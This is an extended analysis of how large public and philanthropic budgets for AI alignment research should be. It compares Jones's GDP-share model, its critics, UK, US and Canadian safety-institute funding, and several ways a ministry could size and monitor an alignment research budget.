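According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 550 times what philanthropists committed to AI safety in 2025 and 170 times what they are expected to commit in 2026. Jones told Gilson he couldn't name the right figure but said it was far above current spending. More recently, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) wrote that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify, but he gave no separate calculation for that amount.

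The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), puts the shortfall even higher, at a factor of 3,000 to 15,000. It compares Jones's figures with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024, which is too low because Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. It also compares philanthropic grants with a budget for everything that might lower the risk.

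Jones's $x$ is any sacrifice of consumption that makes extinction less likely. In his August slides, he suggests safety research, slower AI development, and a focus on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. If a country delayed a new AI model by a year and lost 1% of GDP, that loss would count as spending, just as the output lost in the pandemic does. Jones's model does not determine how much of the total should go to alignment research.

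The model also doesn't limit how fast a field can absorb money. At $500,000 a person, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 researchers, more than the 519,000 people who build AI systems in the United States. At 20–30% growth a year, the 604 technical staff in McAleese's corrected table would need 26 to 38 years to reach 620,000. In the model, a dollar spent tomorrow removes as much risk as one spent nine years later, after people have had time to train. The optimal spending per year in the model is even slightly higher if the danger is 5 years away instead of 10, although in practice a shorter deadline would leave less time to find people who could use the money.

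### Uncertain risks and the value of survival

The 1% risk is as much a judgement as the effectiveness of the spending. Jones considers it conservative because the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari (2023) warns in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (the year on the slides must be a mistake, since they discuss the 2025 paper) that such answers are sensitive to how a question is framed and that people handle small probabilities badly. Jones addresses the uncertainty with simulations that include risks close to zero, but their results depend on the ranges he chose, as the jump from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP shows.

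Lashkari also asks whether a planner who doesn't know the probabilities should average over them. A cautious planner might prepare for the worst plausible risk, which could justify spending more, but one who expects to learn more soon might keep some money back. He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

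In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more but questions the value Jones puts on survival. Jones assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of losing each person separately. American spending on asteroid defence suggests that governments act as if survival were worth less. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion bought a 1.2-in-100,000 reduction in the chance that an asteroid kills the US population within ten years, which implies about $0.75 million a life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, after adjusting for the ten years people live before the danger arrives. Using $0.75 million in his model reduces the baseline budget to zero, even without correcting the cost.

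Chevalier recognises that what a government has spent on asteroids doesn't settle what it ought to spend. In a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Her point about other countries is harder to answer. A country that pays for alignment research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each government has a reason to wait for others to pay. Neither she nor Lashkari mentions the error in counting ten years' costs.

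### Cheaper ways to save lives

A reader of the forum post objected that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, one 2,000th of the $10 million that Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was following the method governments already use to judge safety rules, which counts the country's own citizens. That is a fair answer for a finance ministry comparing road safety with AI safety, but a philanthropist choosing between malaria nets and alignment research would still need to know what the research costs per life saved.

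Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the ordinary cost-benefit case with a costed list of measures. They consider the risk that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least 5 billion people, and propose spending up to $400 billion over a decade on all three. They judge that this would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

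1. Since at least five ninths of humanity would die in such a catastrophe, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

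Under their preferred assumptions, which include a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. They also argue that the programme would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do. Other countries could share the cost, which would make it worthwhile to take measures that no country could justify alone. This partly answers Chevalier's worry, provided governments can agree on who pays.

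The result is weaker for a government that values lives as health services do. At $100,000 for each year of life in good health, Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, just above the cost. At the older American threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be about half the cost, though they believe many individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

Their figure of 0.1 percentage points is also a judgement, so it does not supply the measured return that Jones lacks. They test the three programmes together, so a good pandemic programme could let the package pass even if the AI programme were poor. They can defend the pandemic measures separately, since Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, but there is no comparable record of damage from AI.

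They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year. On their cautious figures, this part of the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The annual amount is about 0.003% of American GDP, and philanthropists already expect to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

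## Turning the figures into a government budget

Governments pay for some AI safety work, but their budgets seldom separate alignment research from testing, regulation and security. They also mix annual figures with multi-year totals, so two programmes announced with similar sums may differ fivefold in annual spending.

### What governments spend now

Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave AISI £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. It intended to maintain current operations, although at 2% inflation the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first. The four-year total of £240 million is 0.4% of the ministry's research budget.

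In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this money covers. If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its total budget will be £100 million a year.

The same package shows how easy it is to overestimate spending on safety research. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for finding weaknesses in computer systems and £60 million for automated cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. With AISI's £120 million, these items come to £455 million, but only AISI's part is likely to include any alignment research.

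AISI does much besides alignment. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, it has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its Challenge Fund, for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems, is worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Outside AISI's own teams, the clearest British spending on alignment is the Alignment Project's £27 million and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)'s £59 million for its safeguards programme. If we leave out OpenAI's £5.6 million and spread the Alignment Project over two years and ARIA's programme over four, the two programmes come to about £25 million a year. That total still includes some money from other private donors and foreign governments.

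The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), signed by members of Congress, puts CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. NIST's budget office puts CAISI's budget at $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts it at $15 million. CAISI mainly tests systems and writes standards.

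The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $100 million for five AI institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. The institutes will work on subjects such as drug development, materials and education, so this is hardly alignment research. NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have also proposed a programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack, which is much closer to alignment. So far they seem to have published a report and a request for comments, but no budget.

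Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs part of the institute's research, also backs the UK's Alignment Project, so adding the Canadian and UK figures could count some money twice. The EU's AI Office mostly supervises companies under the AI Act, and EU research money goes through general programmes such as Horizon Europe. Neither seems to have a separate figure for alignment.

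| Programme | Total | Period | Average per year | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, planned in 2025 | £240 million | 4 years | £60 million | Testing, research and grants |
| AISI, added in October 2026 | £120 million | not stated | £40 million if over 3 years | Testing, research and standards |
| ARIA's safeguards programme | £59 million | several years | £15 million if over 4 years | Research |
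| CAISI | $10–11 million | 1 year | $10–11 million | Testing and standards |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | 5 years | C$10 million | Research and testing |

### Larger programmes proposed in 2026

Most of the recent American proposals would enlarge CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The money would mainly pay for testing commercial systems, including Chinese ones, for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The same request would cut funding for the NIST laboratories around CAISI, which employ many of the government's measurement specialists, by 14%, from $844 million to $729 million.

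IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, puts the amount in a draft law, the Great American AI Act, at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Cybersecurity Dive reports this as $300 million over three years. The House science committee has considered another bill on CAISI. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's chairman supported amendments to raise the amounts in that bill and thought they should perhaps be higher still.

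These bills would only authorise spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate law each year, and it often provides less than the authorised amount. Even the full $100 million would not be an alignment budget that a research ministry elsewhere could copy, because CAISI's duties under the draft include technical guidelines, tools for detecting synthetic content and the licensing of independent inspectors.

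The proposals also start from a list of government tasks. A ministry that wants more research needs another way to decide how much to buy. It could set aside a fixed share of its AI spending, multiply the number of researchers it could add by their cost, or start with a small programme and expand it as long as the work stays good. These methods give very different answers for Britain.

### Setting aside a third

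In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal is easy to explain, and safety spending would automatically keep up with spending on AI. It would also require much less money than the share of GDP that Jones calculated.

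UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most British research money, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year, a third of which is about £133 million.

How much of this would be new money depends on what UKRI already spends on safety, which is unknown. Suppose safety receives 3% of UKRI's AI spending, the same as its share of published AI research under ETO's broad definition. UKRI would then be spending about £12 million a year on safety and £388 million on other AI research. To raise safety's share to a third within the same budget, it would have to move £121 million a year out of other AI research. To make safety a third of a larger total without cutting other research, it would need another £182 million a year.

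The definition matters at least as much. "Safety and ethical use" covers many subjects besides alignment, including fairness, so UKRI could meet part of the target by relabelling projects. Also counting AISI's £60 million would reduce the amount that has to move within the combined budget from £121 million to £81 million without adding any research.

The more serious objection is that a fixed share doesn't depend on what the money would achieve. If UKRI spent another £90 million on AI for hospitals, the rule would require £45 million more for safety, whether or not anyone could use it. A third is a reasonable statement of priorities for people who think safety is badly neglected, but nobody derived it from the returns on extra spending.

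The rule would probably affect companies most. Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety in the one week it reported. At that share, its safety computing would be worth roughly $270 million to $540 million a year, rising to $1.5 billion to $3 billion if the share were one third. That is the same order of magnitude as the total philanthropists expect to commit in 2026.

### Counting places

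A budget based on places starts from the number of researchers whom organisations could hire and supervise, then multiplies it by the full cost of each. Ideally, a ministry would ask every organisation how many people it could take on. A cruder version uses a growth rate instead:

$$\text{extra cost per year}=N\left[(1+g)^{t}-1\right]c$$

Here $N$ is the current number of researchers, $g$ is the field's yearly growth, $t$ is the number of years and $c$ is the cost per researcher. The first version of McAleese's table listed 620 technical FTEs worldwide. The illustrative cost of $500,000 per researcher is close to what Redwood Research may spend per employee. The next table compares growth of 27% a year, roughly the recent rate based on McAleese's headline totals, with growth of 50%.

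| Year | FTEs at 27% | Extra cost in the year | FTEs at 50% | Extra cost in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 620 | none | 620 | none |
| 1 | 787 | $84 million | 930 | $155 million |
| 2 | 1,000 | $190 million | 1,395 | $388 million |
| 3 | 1,270 | $325 million | 2,090 | $735 million |

The three years would cost about $600 million in total at the lower rate and $1.3 billion at the higher one. After that, even if growth stopped, funders would have to keep paying the final year's amount every year to retain the people they had added. If a government spent $600 million over the three years and then ended the funding, 650 people would lose their salaries.

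Governments don't have to pay for all of this growth. If private funders would have kept the field growing by 27% anyway, the first 650 people would have come without public money. Public spending would then account only for the difference between the two paths, about 820 people and $410 million a year by the third year. But if private funding is about to level off, public money might be needed just to keep growth at 27%.

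Whether the field can grow by 50% a year depends on supervision. In the earlier example, where each senior researcher guides two juniors, the field can grow by 20% a year from its own ranks. To reach 50%, each would have to guide 4.4 juniors. Alternatively, if a third of the 620 are senior, the field could recruit people from other subjects who can lead research full-time, about 62 in the first year and more in each later year. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects, many of them led by people from other subjects, but few of those people will work on alignment full-time. It is therefore not certain that the field could use the $735 million well.

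### How an undercount changes the budget

The result is proportional to the starting count, which is the least certain number in the formula. The adjusted counts based on conference papers ran from about 1,350 to 3,300 technical FTEs.

| Starting count | People added in three years at 27% | Extra yearly cost | People added at 50% | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 650 | $325 million | 1,470 | $735 million |
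| 1,350 | 1,415 | $710 million | 3,205 | $1.6 billion |
| 3,300 | 3,460 | $1.7 billion | 7,840 | $3.9 billion |

Raising the count from 620 to 3,300 multiplies the budget by more than five, while raising the growth rate from 27% to 50% slightly more than doubles it. A ministry that trusted the low count and paid for 650 more people would expect to double the field in three years. If the field really had 3,300 people, it would grow by 20% over those three years, or about 6% a year.

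An undercount also makes the field look less able to absorb money than it is. Finding supervisors for 650 newcomers is hard in a field of 620 people but fairly easy in one of 3,300. So the ministry could set its budget too low for its growth target and still worry that it was spending too fast.

The largest figures in the table are probably too high, because most of the people missing from the low count are academics. Universities already pay many of their salaries and provide their offices. At $200,000 each, the 3,460 people would cost about $690 million a year instead of $1.7 billion.

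### Costs that the formula leaves out

Rising pay could add a great deal to the cost. If half of the $500,000 is pay, and a 1% rise in pay brings in 2% more researchers, doubling the field to 1,270 people would require a 43% rise in pay, for existing staff as well as new ones. The extra yearly cost would be about $460 million instead of $325 million, or $1.2 billion instead of $735 million at 50% growth. The supply of researchers may respond more strongly to pay than this, since so many people already work in machine learning, but AI companies' salaries make them harder to recruit.

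The cost of computing is harder to estimate, because the $500,000 includes some computing at prices and quantities from 2023 or earlier. The new British biosecurity laboratory gives an idea of how large this cost can be. According to HM Treasury, the laboratory will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million of credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value. Similar gifts would make an alignment programme cheaper but leave it dependent on the companies whose models it studies.

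A single price per person obscures the fixed costs of secure buildings and machines. If a new institute needs £40 million of facilities before it can start, those facilities cost £2 million per researcher with 20 researchers and £200,000 with 200.

Public money may also displace private money. If other funders would have paid for 30% of the 650 posts but instead spend that money outside the field, the ministry adds only 455 people. To add 650, it would have to pay for about 930 posts, at $465 million a year. DSIT estimates that public research spending in Britain usually has the opposite effect, with each pound bringing in £2 of private research spending. That is a long-run average across all subjects, and alignment produces fewer things to sell than most. The Alignment Project attracted another £12 million after its launch, though some of its backers might have spent the money on safety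 anyway.

Calculating Britain's cost requires one more assumption, the country's share of worldwide growth. AISI and Google DeepMind, both headquartered in London, account for 80 of the 604 people in McAleese's corrected table, or 13%. If Britain paid for a tenth of the new posts, its extra cost in the third year would be $33 million to $74 million, or about £24 million to £55 million. If the starting headcount were 3,300, the extra cost would be £130 million to £290 million.

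### Expanding while quality holds

The third method needs no estimate of the field's size. A funder starts with an amount it is fairly sure it can spend well, measures the quality of the last projects it funded, and spends more next time if they are nearly as good as the first.

A British budget could start at about £20 million a year, based on the Alignment Project. The project could probably have spent about £40 million on its first round before quality fell sharply, which is £20 million a year if the projects last two years. If the budget then rose by half each year, it would be £30 million in the second year, £45 million in the third and £68 million in the fourth. It would not pass the £133 million given by the one-third rule until the sixth year.

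To measure quality, the funder could use the blind expert ratings suggested earlier for the Alignment Project's extra £12 million, this time comparing the first third of projects with the last third. Before the round, it would write down which results would lead it to expand, hold or cut the next round.

Projects take up to two years, so the funder has to make the next annual decision before the ratings arrive, based on the quality of proposals. It can guard against falling standards by giving each new panel a few proposals from earlier rounds, without identifying them. If the panel rates last year's successful proposals well above this year's, the supply of good ideas is probably running out.

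The small number of projects is a bigger difficulty. With 60 projects, the first and last thirds have 20 each, and the comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Combining three similar rounds reduces this to about 0.5. With so little data, the ministry would nearly always expand if its rule were to do so unless quality had clearly fallen, and would almost never expand if it first required proof that quality had held. To choose between these rules, it has to decide whether it would be worse to expand when quality has fallen or to hold back when it hasn't.

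This method can also stop too early. If research in some area needs an expensive laboratory before it produces anything, a small programme there will get poor results, although a larger one might have done well. If very capable AI arrives within five years, a budget that takes six years to reach its full size will be too late.

| Method | British budget per year | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
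| A third of UKRI's AI spending | £133 million in total | What counts as AI research and as safety |
| Places, starting from 620 people worldwide | £24–55 million extra by the third year | The size of the field |
| Places, starting from 3,300 people | £130–290 million extra by the third year | The cost of each academic |
| Gradual expansion | £20 million, then £30 million, then £45 million | How well experts can judge quality |

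These amounts don't cover quite the same work, since the first includes ethics and the last covers only alignment grants. A ministry that has to choose can best use the second method to set an upper limit on spending and the third to decide how quickly to approach it. The one-third rule is more useful for checking whether a large AI budget leaves out safety.

### When a trial is worth the delay

Starting small delays useful research, but it can avoid wasted spending. Suppose a £100 million programme has an even chance of producing benefits worth £200 million or only £20 million. Going ahead at once would give an expected benefit of £110 million, a net gain of £10 million. Alternatively, a £10 million trial could first show which case is true, even if it produced nothing else. The ministry would then spend the £100 million only in the good case, for an expected net gain of £40 million after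 paying for the trial.

If waiting for the trial reduces the £200 million benefit by 20%, the net gain is £20 million, which is still better than going ahead at once. The two choices are equal if waiting reduces the benefit by 30%. A real trial would sometimes produce the wrong result, so the acceptable delay is shorter. The argument for a trial is strongest when a ministry is very unsure about returns and thinks it has time. People who expect dangerous AI within two or three years can reasonably reject it.

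A ministry can reduce what it loses by waiting if it spends first on whatever will limit the field later. In the earlier example, 50 research managers allowed the field to take on 200 more juniors. At that rate, 20 managers costing £4 million a year would allow for 80 juniors, who would cost another £16 million. If the ministry hires the managers in the first year, the second year's larger budget can pay for supervised posts. Early spending on shared benchmarks and test software helps in the same way. Computers, however, go out of date quickly, so a new programme would usually do better to rent them.

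Funding for training should come with funding for jobs, since more juniors already want to enter the field than it can supervise. Employers also need to be able to pay enough to hire experienced people. The draft American law would let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Without that exception, a larger budget may pay for equipment and junior staff but few people who can lead research. Even with it, CAISI may recruit some of those people from non-profit safety groups, which would add less to the field than hiring from outside it.

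### Commitments over several years

Researchers who leave another subject need some assurance that the money will last, which American agencies can seldom give. In June 2026, less than four months before the 2027 fiscal year began, Congress was still working on NIST's budget, and CAISI's managers couldn't know whether they would have $11 million, $28 million or some other amount. A director in that position would be unwise to offer 30 people permanent jobs.

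Britain's four-year plans are better for recruitment, although DSIT treats its figures as a guide. It lets programmes with unavoidable delays move some money between years, and it can take money from programmes that underspend or don't deliver. An alignment fund that received few good proposals and refused the rest might therefore lose its money, which would give its managers a reason to approve weak projects before the end of the year. Letting the fund carry unspent money forward for two years would largely remove that reason.

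ARIA's arrangement is more suitable. Its planned budget rises from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30, and DSIT will look for ways to add to it each year if new opportunities arise. An alignment programme could have a guaranteed minimum, with increases that depend on results. The minimum should cover the full cost of every grant already made. The freeze in NIH's budget was so hard on young scientists partly because earlier commitments took up most of the money that could have funded new grants.

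The same guarantee makes the spending easier to stop. If quality falls, the ministry can make fewer new awards, let existing projects finish and give a year's notice of the change. Spending then declines over two or three years, and a student who has just started doesn't lose her supervisor halfway through.

### Publishing the scores

None of this works unless the funder keeps and publishes the scores and follow-up records needed to compare applicants just above and below the cutoff. Doing this from the first round costs little, but the records may be impossible to reconstruct five years later.

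Ordinary grant monitoring can't show whether a grant was needed. AISI's Challenge Fund pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. These reports show whether grantees did what they promised, but not whether they met the fund's condition that the work would not have happened without its support. Only looking at what similar applicants did after being refused can help to answer that.

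Published scores may embarrass ministers if a project with a low score received money or one with a high score did not. Published scores would also let governments combine their data. If Britain, Canada and Australia each ran one round of 60 projects a year and used the same scoring, together they could study as many projects in one year as a single country could in three. Australia and a Canadian research institute already support the Alignment Project, so they would have common criteria to start from.
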